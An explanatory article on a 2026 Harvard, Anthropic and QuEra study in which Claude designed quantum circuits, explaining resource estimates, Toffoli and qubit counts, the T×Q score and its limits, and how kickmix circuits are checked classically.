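# How Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra measured Claude's quantum circuits without running them on quantum hardware

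## What did the study do, and what is a resource estimate?

A quantum circuit is the list of operations that a quantum computer carries out to run all or part of an algorithm. In October 2026 four researchers from Harvard University, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum hardware company QuEra Computing published circuits designed by Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's large language model, for eight tasks in numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, physics simulation and number theory. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that in seven of the tasks, Claude's circuits need fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive type of operation) than the best earlier circuits. In the eighth, Claude found a new design for modular inversion, a step in elliptic curve arithmetic, that offers a better trade-off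 between qubits and Toffoli gates.

The team used a program on an ordinary computer to check each design and count the qubits and gates it would need, without running any of these circuits on a quantum computer. Researchers call such a count a resource estimate. The gains are the differences between these counts and the counts for older circuits.

Andi Gu of Harvard's physics department led the work as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, and Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored the project. The other two authors, Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin, are also Harvard physicists, and Lukin has a post at QuEra, a Boston company that builds quantum computers from neutral atoms. They posted the preprint, a paper released before journal review, on 15 October 2026. Anthropic published its own account, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), a day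 later. Anthropic sells Claude, which designed the circuits, and QuEra sells quantum computers, so both have something to gain from the result. However, the team released its circuits and checking code, and a reader who knows some Python can rerun the checks on a normal computer, as the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) points out in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*.

### Qubits, gates and noise

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which engineers build from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each has a number called an amplitude. Several qubits together can be in a superposition of strings of zeros and ones, called basis states. Three qubits have eight basis states, and n qubits have 2^n.

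Measuring the qubits gives only one string, at random, with a probability that depends on the size of its amplitude, so a quantum computer cannot try every answer at once and read off the right one. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, an effect called interference. Interference is easy to disrupt, and a good part of the resources a quantum circuit uses go into protecting it.

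Gates are the elementary operations, each acting on a few qubits. Someone has to translate an algorithm into a sequence of gates before a machine can run it, and doing so efficiently is among the hardest open problems in the field, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Designing better quantum circuits with AI*. The Toffoli gate, which acts on three qubits, matters most here. It flips the third qubit if the first two are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing. If the third qubit starts at 0, it ends up holding the logical AND of the first two. A designer can build addition, multiplication and the rest of ordinary arithmetic from this operation and some gates that take fewer resources.

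Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb real qubits and cause errors. Physicists call these disturbances noise. A long calculation on unprotected qubits would fail well before it finished. Error correction spreads the information of one qubit over several and repeatedly measures whether they are still consistent with each other. A classical program uses any mismatches to work out which error probably happened, so that the machine can compensate for it. The qubits in the hardware are called physical qubits, and the protected qubit they encode together is called a logical qubit.

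Gu and colleagues count logical qubits. The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the hardware and the error-correcting code. In a trial by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, 12 logical qubits took 97 physical ones, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). A newer code from Caltech and the company Oratomic encodes 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *Mitten Codes*, but so far only in simulation, and that count excludes the additional qubits that check for errors. Designing the circuits that prepare and protect logical qubits is a separate task, and researchers have begun using language models for it too. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a search for circuits that prepare logical states and switch between codes.

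### Why ordinary arithmetic is expensive on a quantum computer

Large quantum algorithms use much of their resources on classical calculations, such as evaluating a function, decoding an error-correcting code, multiplying numbers modulo a prime or looking up a table. A laptop can do any of these in moments. On a quantum computer, the inputs may be in superposition, which Gu and colleagues say imposes two constraints.

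A quantum circuit cannot branch on its input the way an ordinary program can. If a program uses 10 gates on even numbers and 1,000 on odd ones, an ordinary computer checks the number and runs only the part it needs. A number in a superposition of even and odd has no single value to check, and measuring it would destroy the superposition. The circuit therefore contains both parts in a fixed order, with controls that make each part act only on the matching inputs. Every run uses all 1,010 gates, plus any gates needed for the controls. For the same reason, a loop that repeats until finished has to become a fixed number of rounds.

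This changes which algorithms are worth using. One of the eight tasks was a decoder for Reed-Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. The earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose sequence of steps depends on the input. Claude switched to the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times, as Antipov (2026) describes in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab.

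The other constraint is reversibility. Apart from measurement, every operation on qubits can run backwards, so a circuit cannot simply overwrite or discard a value. As Shukla writes in the course outline *Quantum Oracle Engineering*, "there is no delete". The circuit has to return temporary values to zero by undoing the steps that produced them, which is called uncomputation.

Suppose, for example, that a circuit must check whether three qubits a, b and c are all 1 and write the answer to an output qubit. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit needs a temporary working qubit w, called an ancilla, which starts at 0.

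1. A Toffoli gate with controls a and b flips w. Now w holds "a and b".
2. A Toffoli gate with controls w and c flips the output, which now holds "a and b and c".
3. The circuit repeats the first gate. It flips w under exactly the same condition as before, which brings w back to 0.

An ordinary program would stop after step 2, with the right answer in place. But suppose b is 1, c is 0, and a is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The output is correctly 0 in both halves of the superposition, but w is 0 in the half where a is 0 and 1 in the half where a is 1, so a and w are entangled.

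Suppose the algorithm next applies a Hadamard gate to a, which turns this particular superposition back into a plain 0. If w is clean, measuring a gives 0 every time. If w still holds its record, the two halves of the superposition can no longer interfere, and measuring a gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The leftover record then ruins the calculation even though the output qubit was right. Step 3 prevents this, but it brings the total to three Toffoli gates when two would have produced the answer.

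In a circuit with thousands of temporary values, the designer must repeatedly decide when to clear them. A value occupies a qubit until the circuit clears it. If the circuit needs the value again after that, it has to recompute it, which takes more gates. Reducing the number of qubits therefore tends to increase the number of gates, and vice versa, so a redesign that lowers both is notable.

The eighth task, modular inversion, involves the same problem. The inverse of a number is the number you multiply it by to get a remainder of 1 after dividing by a fixed modulus. Modulo 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1. A classical method called divsteps finds inverses quickly, but each of its steps takes one of several paths, and undoing a step requires knowing which path it took. Recording every path would take many qubits, so Claude's circuit works out part of the record from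 the numbers it still holds. 林 adds that working backwards also takes computation, so the circuits recover the paths that need little of it and store the others.

If an application can tolerate a small chance of error, the designer may leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs would use, and Gu and colleagues allow for this. The share of inputs on which a circuit may be wrong is called its failure budget.

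### How the search worked

The team wrote a plain-language specification for each of the eight circuits and supplied an evaluator, a program separate from Claude that checks a proposed circuit and scores it. Claude wrote Python code that builds a circuit, the evaluator returned either errors or a score, and Claude revised the design and tried again. The score is the Toffoli count multiplied by the largest number of qubits in use at any one moment, and lower is better. Having Claude write a program makes sense because listing every gate individually would be impractical. One of the circuits for point addition, the task of adding two points on an elliptic curve, has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, which code can generate with loops.

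Gu and colleagues call this an evolutionary framework. The search follows several approaches in parallel and keeps promising candidates as starting points for new ones. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, called relatively weak language models many times over many generations, according to *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*. Newer models with tools and good feedback can do more of the reasoning within each attempt. Google DeepMind later built AlphaEvolve, which has an open-source counterpart called OpenEvolve. A different team adapted OpenEvolve for quantum circuits and, in *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, divides the strategy into mutation, evaluation and selection. In the mutation step, a language model rewrites a candidate, which is much more purposeful than the random changes of biological evolution.

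Older automatic optimizers typically start from a correct circuit and apply only rewrites that provably preserve its function, because testing a general quantum circuit directly would take either an enormous classical simulation or a large working quantum computer. This keeps the circuit correct, but the optimizers can only reach variations on the one they began with. With an evaluator that reliably rejects wrong circuits, Claude could discard the old algorithm and propose another, as it did with the Reed-Solomon decoder. This approach depends heavily on the evaluator, which works only because circuits of this type have a special structure.

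The run on point addition took about 53 hours. According to Antipov, Claude's first rules for recovering the lost paths worked only on small examples. Claude then analyzed the problem mathematically, derived new algebraic relations and used them to get a general formula. It tested the formula numerically and wrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof covers the mathematics of the method but not the complete circuit or its gate counts.

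Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own", which seems a fair description of the loop itself. People wrote the starting instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely, but no human stepped in during normal cycles. The researchers did substantial work before the loop began. They picked the tasks, defined what counted as a correct answer, and chose the score. A search like this one will reduce whatever the score measures and neglect whatever it leaves out, so the choice of score shapes the kind of circuit it produces.

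### What a resource estimate is

A resource estimate calculates what a quantum circuit would need to run, using only its design, much as a builder lists materials from an architect's plans. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a quantum attack on a cipher: build the circuit, then measure its qubit count, Toffoli count and Toffoli depth (roughly, how many layers of Toffoli gates must run one after another). The paper describes this as manual work that takes expert knowledge, and an expert has to redo it for every new cipher and resource target.

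Resource estimates can be logical or physical, and the two are easy to confuse. A logical estimate counts logical qubits and gates and assumes error correction. Two people who apply the same counting rules to the same circuit should get the same number. A physical estimate also covers how many hardware elements a machine would need and how long it would run, which requires assumptions about error rates, gate speeds and the error-correcting code. In October 2026, the hardware company Alice & Bob published a physical estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take 22,593 of its "cat" qubits and three days of running time, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *Alice & Bob*. The figures from Gu and colleagues are logical estimates for an unspecified machine. For example, the point-addition circuit with about four million Toffoli gates uses 935 logical qubits at its peak.

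The field relies on such calculations because the machines that would run these circuits do not exist yet. Today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits, which Anthropic calls too few for many of the algorithms that could offer a practical advantage. In the Quantinuum and JPMorganChase trial, the largest run of an optimization algorithm called QAOA used 12 logical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, and Quantum.world notes that the researchers did not claim fault tolerance for the whole computation. By comparison, point addition alone would take 935 logical qubits and millions of Toffoli gates, and an attack on an elliptic-curve key repeats it many times.

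A classical computer can't replace the missing quantum computer by brute force either, because simulating 935 qubits in full would require tracking 2^935 amplitudes, a number with 282 digits.

So designers have worked on paper for decades. Shukla says that most claims of quantum speedup "depend on an oracle that exists only on paper". An oracle is a subroutine that the algorithm calls, and the algorithm's inventor often assumes that somebody else will build it. Writing the oracle as an explicit circuit and counting its gates is better than assuming it exists. Other groups that use language models also work on paper. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs together with machine-checked proofs of their correctness and cost. They report improvements of 12-fold for simulations relevant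 to fusion and 8-fold for photochemistry, and describe the algorithms as ones "that today's classical and quantum computers cannot test".

A resource estimate is useful before the hardware exists because it gives engineers a machine size to aim for. If a better circuit halves the number of logical qubits an application needs, a smaller machine is enough, and engineers may be able to build it sooner. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's statement that practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated". Better circuits don't improve the hardware itself. Qubits still lose their state to noise, and a working machine still needs error correction, fast decoders and elaborate control electronics, as Antipov points out. How much a better circuit reduces the required machine size also depends on the circuit's share of the application's total resource use, and on whether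 Toffoli gates and logical qubits are the right things to count.

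## What do the Toffoli and qubit counts measure, and why multiply them?

The evaluator scores a circuit by multiplying its Toffoli count by its peak qubit count. This score leaves out every other kind of gate, although Toffolis are usually a small minority. Some recent circuits for factoring large numbers have almost 90 two-qubit gates for each Toffoli. The score ignores these other gates because of how quantum computers correct errors, and that reason holds better for some machines than for others.

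### The Toffoli gate

This table gives the Toffoli gate's full behavior, with a and b as the controls and t as the target:

| a | b | t before | t after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate swaps the last two rows of the table and leaves the others unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original state. It acts on each basis state in a superposition according to the same table.

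A CNOT gate is a Toffoli with one control instead of two. IBM's *Simulating classical computations* explains that these two gates and the NOT gate are enough to rebuild any circuit of ordinary logic gates. When the target qubit starts at 0, a Toffoli computes the AND of its two controls, and a CNOT copies its control bit. An OR is an AND with NOT gates on its inputs and output, because "a or b" is false only when both are false. Copying and flipping bits therefore takes no Toffolis, so the Toffoli count of an arithmetic circuit is roughly the number of ANDs in it.

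### Why other gates are nearly free

NOT and CNOT are Clifford gates, as are the Hadamard gate and the controlled-Z (CZ) gate, which reverses the sign of the amplitude when both of its qubits are 1. The most widely studied error-correcting code, the surface code, stores each logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. The patch's side length, d, is the code distance, and larger patches have fewer logical errors. A machine can carry out Clifford gates on these patches fairly directly. A logical NOT needs no physical operation, because the control software can just record that the qubit's value has flipped.

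The Toffoli gate has no such shortcut. To perform one, the machine prepares separate qubits in what is called a magic state, then uses that state up through measurements and Clifford gates. A freshly made magic state is too noisy to use, so a section of the machine called a factory turns many poor copies into fewer good ones, a process called distillation. In 2025, physicists including Lukin reported in *Nature* that they had distilled magic states on logical qubits.

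In *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, the Google researchers Gidney and Fowler describe a factory that produces one magic state for a Toffoli gate every 5.5d rounds of error correction. It covers 12d by 6d, the area of 72 patches. A standard surface-code CNOT occupies three patches for about 2d rounds. Multiplying area by time gives 396 units for the Toffoli and about 6 for the CNOT, a ratio of about 66. With a ratio that large, it is reasonable to rank circuits by their Toffoli counts alone, provided that none has an enormous number of CNOTs.

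The Toffoli count also determines how reliable the magic states have to be. If one physical gate in a thousand fails, Gidney and Fowler's factory makes about ten billion states on average before it produces a bad one. An algorithm with more Toffolis than that needs a better factory, but enlarging this one by about 20% raises the average to about a trillion states.

### T gates and Toffoli gates

Many papers count T gates instead. A T gate shifts the phase of a qubit's 1 state by 45 degrees and leaves its 0 state unchanged. It is also outside the Clifford family and consumes a magic state. *Efficient Quantum Modular Reduction* (Lee, Kook and colleagues, 2026) describes its resource use on the surface code as "dominant compared with Clifford gates".

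A textbook Toffoli gate contains seven T gates. In 2018 Craig Gidney showed in *Halving the cost of quantum addition* that a construction called a temporary logical AND needs only four if the target starts at 0. Dividing a T count by four therefore makes it comparable with a Toffoli count, at least for circuits built this way.

The conversion rate is different in the other direction. A Toffoli takes four T gates to build, but Gidney and Fowler's method turns its magic state into only two T states, with the help of another T state that isn't used up. An earlier factory needed 6.5d rounds for each T state, or 26d for the four in a Toffoli, while making the Toffoli state directly takes 5.5d. Gidney and Fowler's claim of a roughly fivefold speedup for Toffoli-heavy algorithms is based on this difference. If one paper counts T gates and another counts Toffolis, a reader who uses the wrong rate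 to compare them can be off by a factor of two.

### Clearing an AND by measurement

Gidney's construction has another advantage, which is that erasing the AND takes no T gates. Suppose an ancilla w holds "a and b". The obvious way to clear it is to repeat the Toffoli, which doubles the cost. The alternative is to measure it, in a way that reveals nothing about a or b:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to w. This turns a 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and a 1 into the same combination with a minus sign on the 1.
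2. Measure w. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever a and b are.
3. If the result is 0, the record has gone and the other qubits are as they should be. If it is 1, every basis state in which a and b are both 1 has picked up a minus sign. A CZ gate on a and b reverses exactly those signs.
4. Reset w to 0, ready for its next use.

Measuring w directly would reveal whether a and b were both 1, which would destroy part of the superposition. Measuring it after the Hadamard has only one side effect, a pattern of signs that a Clifford gate can repair.

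In the earlier circuit that checks whether a, b and c are all 1, this brings the count back from three Toffolis to two.

The repair needs no Toffolis because w holds the AND of two qubits that the circuit still has. If the measured qubits held an entry from a large lookup table, the unwanted signs would follow a more complicated pattern, and removing them could take Toffolis. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign a circuit for breaking RSA encryption. One of their early versions used an additional 3.23 million Toffolis per run for delayed phase corrections. A later version avoids those Toffolis by repairing the signs with Clifford gates soon after each measurement.

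### Counting the gates in an adder

An addition circuit shows how these rules produce counts. It takes two n-bit numbers, a and b, and replaces b with their sum, dropping any overflow. As in school arithmetic, the circuit starts at the lowest digit and carries. The carry out of each column is 1 if at least two of the column's three bits (one from a, one from b and the incoming carry c) are 1.

That rule seems to need several ANDs, but one is enough. The next carry equals

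c ⊕ ((a ⊕ c) AND (b ⊕ c)),

where ⊕ means "flip if the other bit is 1", which is what a CNOT does. To add 6 (0110) and 3 (0011), for instance, the circuit computes the three carries 0, 1 and 1. Combining each column's bits with its carry gives 1001, which is 9.

An n-bit addition requires n − 1 carries, because the circuit doesn't use the carry out of the top column. Each carry takes one Toffoli to compute and one ancilla to store, so the circuit uses n − 1 of each. It then works back down from the top column, writing each sum bit and clearing the carries by measurement. The two numbers occupy another 2n qubits, so the peak is 3n − 1 qubits.

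Suppose the circuit should add a to b only if a control qubit k is 1. It can compute the AND of k with each bit of a, which gives a if k is 1 and zero if k is 0, and add the result to b. This takes n more Toffolis and n more ancillas. The circuit can clear the extra ancillas by measurement without using more Toffolis, so the total is 2n − 1 Toffolis in every run, whether or not k is 1.

| Type of adder | Toffolis | Ancillas | Toffolis for 256 bits | Peak qubits for 256 bits |
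|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries cleared by measurement | n − 1 | n − 1 | 255 | 767 |
| Carries cleared by repeating the Toffolis | 2(n − 1) | n − 1 | 510 | 767 |
| Controlled, cleared by measurement | 2n − 1 | 2n − 1 | 511 | 1,024 |
| Compact adder (Cuccaro and others, 2004) | about 2n | 1 | about 512 | 513 |

The compact adder in the last row stores its carries in the qubits of the input numbers, so it needs hardly any working space. But it can't clear the carries with the measurement trick, and it uses about twice as many Toffolis.

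So an "if" in front of an addition doubles its Toffoli count, at least in this simple design. A designer can avoid the doubling when the number to be added is a constant known in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that a Toffoli with a constant for one of its controls becomes a CNOT or disappears. The circuit can then prepare "the constant if k is 1, otherwise zero" with CNOTs alone, and the controlled addition takes no more Toffolis than a plain one.

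Li and colleagues' circuit divides with fewer adders than the textbook method. The textbook method subtracts the divisor and, if the result is negative, adds it back, so each step contains two adders. Their circuit leaves the negative result in place and, in the next step, adds the divisor instead of subtracting it. Each step therefore has to either add or subtract, but the same adder can do both, because flipping every bit of a number, adding the divisor, and flipping every bit again subtracts the divisor. For example, to subtract 3 from 5 with four bits, the circuit flips 5 (0101) to get 10 (1010), adds 3 to get 13 (1101), and flips again to get 2 (0010). CNOTs controlled by the qubit that holds the choice flip the bits, so choosing takes no Toffolis. Together with some trimming of the adders, this reduced that stage from 504 Toffolis to an average of 238 for each of the nearly 20,000 primes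 that the circuit works with.

### Counting rules

Different counting rules can give different totals for the same circuit. Li and colleagues, who write out their gates in the file format of Gu and colleagues, count each AND, each Toffoli and each controlled swap (a gate that exchanges two qubits if a control is 1) as one Toffoli. Under these rules, a b-bit adder takes b − 1 Toffolis.

Gidney's widely used 2025 estimate for breaking RSA uses b − 2 Toffolis for the same adder. This difference of one gate per adder changes the totals by only 1.0% to 2.4%, but it determines whether one of Li and colleagues' circuits, with 2,433 qubits, stays below a billion Toffolis. That circuit needs 0.978 billion under Gidney's rule and 1.001 billion under the stricter one. Li and colleagues report both numbers, and another of their circuits, with 2,485 qubits, stays below a billion under either rule.

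Qubit counts have the same problem. A formula for Gidney's design gives 1,399 logical qubits, but simulating the circuit gives 1,435, because the formula leaves out 36 temporary ancillas. Some Toffoli counts are averages. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), which compares published designs for attacking the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin, notes that Babbush and colleagues derive their totals from the average number of Toffolis that the circuit executes. An average makes sense if measurement results determine whether some gates run, but a single run can exceed it.

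林 reports that Gu and colleagues' totals for point addition cover the complete operation on a 256-bit curve, including the reversible cleanup. Counting only until the answer appeared would give a smaller but much less useful total.

### What sets the peak qubit count

The peak qubit count is the largest number of qubits the circuit uses at once, however briefly, including the inputs, the outputs and every ancilla that holds a value at that moment. A circuit that uses 500 qubits for an hour and 900 for a second has a peak of 900.

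A four-step calculation illustrates how much recomputation a lower peak can require. Each step uses the previous result and stores its own in a new register (a group of qubits that holds one number), and the circuit needs only the final result. The direct approach computes all four steps, then undoes the third, second and first. That takes seven evaluations of a step and four registers at the peak.

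A thriftier circuit computes steps 1 and 2 and immediately undoes step 1. It then computes steps 3 and 4 and undoes step 3. Now it holds results 2 and 4, and to get rid of result 2 it has to recompute result 1, use it to undo step 2, and then undo step 1 again. It needs nine evaluations but never more than three registers. Applying the idea repeatedly to longer calculations saves far more space and adds far more work:

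| Steps in the calculation | Keep everything: evaluations | Keep everything: registers | Clear early: evaluations | Clear early: registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 31 | 16 | 81 | 5 |
| 64 | 127 | 64 | 729 | 7 |

There are many schedules in between. *Reqomp* (2024), from ETH Zurich, describes software that finds them automatically for a given circuit and qubit limit. Designers can also look for working space among qubits that are already in use. Khattar and Gidney (2024), in *Rise of conditionally clean ancillae for efficient quantum circuit constructions*, use qubits that are certain to be 0 whenever some other condition holds, so a circuit can treat them as empty in the cases where it matters. Their method checks whether the first two bits of a number are all 1, then the first three, and so on up to all n, with about 3n Toffolis. It needs at most five or so additional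 ancillas for any number that a computer could store. The usual method takes about n Toffolis but needs about n ancillas.

The peak qubit count is taken over the whole circuit, so a designer can't judge a component in isolation. Suppose a circuit needs one 256-bit addition, and the rest of it uses a million Toffolis and at most 600 qubits. The adder that clears its carries by measurement uses half as many Toffolis as the compact one, but it raises the peak to 767 qubits. The compact adder uses 513 qubits, so the peak stays at 600, which is 22% lower. Its roughly 257 additional Toffolis hardly matter in a total of a million.

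The reverse also happens. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) describes a point-addition circuit that uses ancillas to load constants from lookup tables. In two of the designs it covers, enough qubits are idle during the lookups that the effect on the total qubit count is negligible. A third has too few idle qubits and has to load the coordinates one at a time.

### Multiplying the two counts

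With T for the Toffoli count and Q for the peak qubit count, the combined cost C is

C = T × Q

For the point-addition circuit, T × Q is 4,006,673 × 935, or about 3.75 billion. If the machine performs one Toffoli after another at a steady rate, T is proportional to the running time. Q measures how much of the computer the calculation occupies. Multiplying them gives a rough space-time volume, a little like counting person-hours.

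The machine has to correct errors on every logical qubit in every round, even on idle ones, and each qubit has a small chance of failing each time. The number of opportunities for failure therefore grows with both the number of qubits and the running time, so a circuit with a smaller volume can tolerate a higher error rate per logical qubit. This may allow smaller patches and so fewer physical qubits.

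Multiplication also suits an automated search, which needs a single number to rank candidates. Adding the counts would also give one number, but 935 qubits would barely affect a total that includes four million Toffolis. In a product, a 10% cut in either count lowers the score by 10%. A change that adds 10% more qubits still lowers the score if it removes more than about 9.1% of the Toffolis.

Other researchers use the same measure. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* ranks designs by the volume of one complete run of Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for breaking this kind of encryption. Its baseline has 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million Toffolis. A design by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) has 835 qubits but 1.98 billion Toffolis, so its volume is 28.9 times as large. Luo and colleagues were trying to minimize the number of logical qubits, and their design has the fewest of the published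 designs in the comparison. It would fit on a machine with 1,000 logical qubits, which is too small for the baseline.

### How the weighting changes the ranking

Circuits with nearly equal scores can have very different qubit and Toffoli counts. One of Li and colleagues' factoring circuits uses 1,306 qubits and 6.29 billion Toffolis, for a score of 8.22 trillion. A version of Gidney's uses 1,863 qubits and 4.49 billion Toffolis, for a score of 8.36 trillion. The scores are within 2% of each other, but Gidney's circuit uses 43% more qubits and Li and colleagues' uses 40% more Toffolis.

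Li and colleagues simulated 28 versions of Gidney's design, and four of them show how much depends on the formula. The last column squares the number of qubits, as someone might who found qubits much harder to get than time:

| Peak qubits (Q) | Toffolis (T), billions | T × Q, trillions | T × Q², quadrillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,323 | 10.96 | 14.50 | 19.18 |
| 1,435 | 6.39 | 9.17 | 13.15 |
| 1,691 | 4.71 | 7.96 | 13.45 |
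| 1,863 | 4.49 | 8.36 | 15.57 |

Each row in the table is best by some measure. The 1,323-qubit version has the fewest qubits, and the 1,863-qubit version has the fewest Toffolis. The 1,691-qubit version has the lowest T × Q, and the 1,435-qubit version has the lowest T × Q². Gidney was trying to fit the calculation onto fewer than a million physical qubits, so he had good reason not to minimize T × Q. He published the 1,435-qubit version, although its T × Q is 15% higher than the lowest in the table.

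The rules for counting qubits can change which method has the lower product. In the four-step example, keeping everything takes seven evaluations and four registers, for a product of 28, while clearing early takes nine evaluations and three registers, for a product of 27. These register counts leave out the register that holds the input. Including it raises the products to 35 and 36, so keeping everything then has the lower product.

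When a new circuit has fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis than the old one, any sensible formula based on these two counts will rank it higher. Gu and colleagues report improvements in both counts for seven of their eight tasks. The choice of formula still affects how large the gain appears. If a circuit halves both counts, the product of the two counts falls by a factor of four, though the machine needs to be only half as large and the Toffolis take half as long.

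### What the combined cost leaves out

T stands in for time, but the actual running time also depends on how many gates can run at once. Toffoli depth, the number of layers that must run in sequence, is a better guide to running time, and Jang and colleagues count it separately. In the adder above, each carry depends on the one before, so its 255 Toffolis form 255 layers. Other adders work out many carries in parallel, and *Encoded reversible addition in constant Toffoli depth* (2026) describes addition whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the numbers, provided that they are in a special encoding. The product of the Toffoli and qubit counts doesn't reflect lower depth. It may even be higher for a faster circuit, because parallel work usually takes more ancillas. Lee and colleagues, for example, add a temporary ancilla to each AND so that its four T gates need one layer instead of two.

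How much this matters depends on the supply of magic states. Suppose two circuits each have 1,000 qubits and a million Toffolis, but one performs the Toffolis one at a time and the other performs them in 10,000 layers of 100. Multiplying qubits by Toffolis gives the same result for both. On a machine with one factory, they also take about the same time, because the Toffolis have to wait for magic states. With 100 factories, the parallel circuit could finish up to 100 times sooner. But 100 factories of Gidney and Fowler's design would take up as much space as 7,200 logical qubits, and Q doesn't include that space.

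The score also leaves out Clifford gates, which may be the more serious omission. In Li and colleagues' circuits, the number of two-qubit Clifford gates per Toffoli rises from about 13 in the 1,306-qubit version to nearly 90 in versions that save Toffolis by sharing lookups. By these ratios, both ends of the range have some 80 to 90 billion two-qubit Clifford gates, though the end that shares lookups has less than a sixth as many Toffolis.

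Whether that is a problem depends on how the resources needed for a Toffoli compare with those for a CNOT. If a Toffoli needs 66 times as many, the saving is still large. If it needs only ten times as many, the total resources for the gates fall by about a third, even though the Toffoli count falls by about 85%. Li and colleagues add that a surface-code machine could run many of these CNOTs in parallel, so the actual resources needed would depend on the layout.

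T × Q also leaves out layout, treating all pairs of qubits as equally easy to connect. Two logical qubits can interact only if they are next to each other or have a free path between them, and on a flat chip those paths take up space.

Measurement also adds delays. Clearing an AND takes no Toffolis, but the machine has to read out the ancilla, decode the result, and determine whether a CZ is needed before anything that depends on the correction can continue. On hardware with slow measurements, these delays could take up much of the running time of a circuit with millions of such steps. A designer who cared mainly about speed might prefer to repeat some Toffolis instead.

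The score can also make a circuit look worse than it is. Multiplying by the peak qubit count treats every qubit as busy from start to finish, even if the circuit needs that many only briefly. A larger program might be able to use the idle qubits for another task.

According to 林, Gu and colleagues note in their preprint that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. The hardware is also changing in ways that affect how heavily Toffolis should count. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gidney, Shutty and Jones, subtitled "growing T states as cheap as CNOT gates", on a newer way to make magic states called cultivation. Quantinuum's *A New State in Quantum Computing* (July 2026) described an experiment with an exotic state of matter that allows protected gates of every kind needed for quantum computing and could reduce the need for distillation. If Toffolis come to need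 almost as few resources as CNOTs, a search that minimizes T × Q will be optimizing for something that no longer dominates a circuit's requirements. Qubits may also be a hard limit instead of something to trade for Toffolis. A machine with room for 900 logical qubits can't run the 935-qubit point-addition circuit, however few Toffolis the circuit has, so a circuit that fits would be more useful even with a worse score.

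## How can a classical program check a circuit too large to simulate?

Full simulation can't be used to check the 935-qubit circuit for point addition, because it would have to track 2^935 amplitudes. Even a 40-qubit circuit has about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, which would take about 18 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. The Google researchers Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, put the practical limit for checking an arbitrary circuit at roughly 40 qubits. They add that the problem is QMA-complete, so even a quantum computer probably has no fast way to solve it.

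Yet Gu and colleagues were able to check the 935-qubit circuit on an ordinary computer, because an arithmetic circuit needs only a few kinds of gate, and none of them turns one basis state into several.

### Following one string of bits

If the qubits hold a definite string of zeros and ones, called a basis state, a NOT, CNOT or Toffoli gate can only change it into another such string. A CZ gate leaves the string alone and at most reverses its sign. A machine that starts in a single basis state is therefore still in a single basis state after millions of these gates, and a classical program can track it by storing one bit for each qubit and one sign.

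For the point-addition circuit, that comes to 935 bits and a sign, or about 117 bytes, plus the results of any measurements. 林 reports, based on the study's public code, that the evaluator tracks one set of bits and one sign for each input it tests.

The running time grows with the number of gates, not the number of amplitudes. Khattar and colleagues' simulator, a different program from the study's, can build a circuit of 86 million gates in under five seconds on one processor core. It ran 102,400 tests of a Reed-Solomon decoder in 150 seconds. Much of the speed comes from processing 64 to 512 test runs together. The simulator stores each qubit's bits from those runs side by side, so one processor instruction updates them all.

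Each run covers only one input, though. A single point on a 256-bit curve already has about 2^256 possible values, which is too many to run, so the evaluator tests a random sample.

### Which operations the method allows

Google researchers named circuits of this type "kickmix circuits" in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026). The name combines "kickback", the sign change that a measurement can cause, with the mixing of classical states.

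This table shows what common operations do to a single basis state and whether a simulator of this kind can follow them:

| Operation | Effect on one basis state | Can the simulator follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, CNOT, Toffoli, swap | Gives another basis state | Yes |
| Z, CZ | May reverse the sign | Yes |
| T gate and other phase rotations | Turns the phase by some angle | Yes, if it stores an angle instead of a sign |
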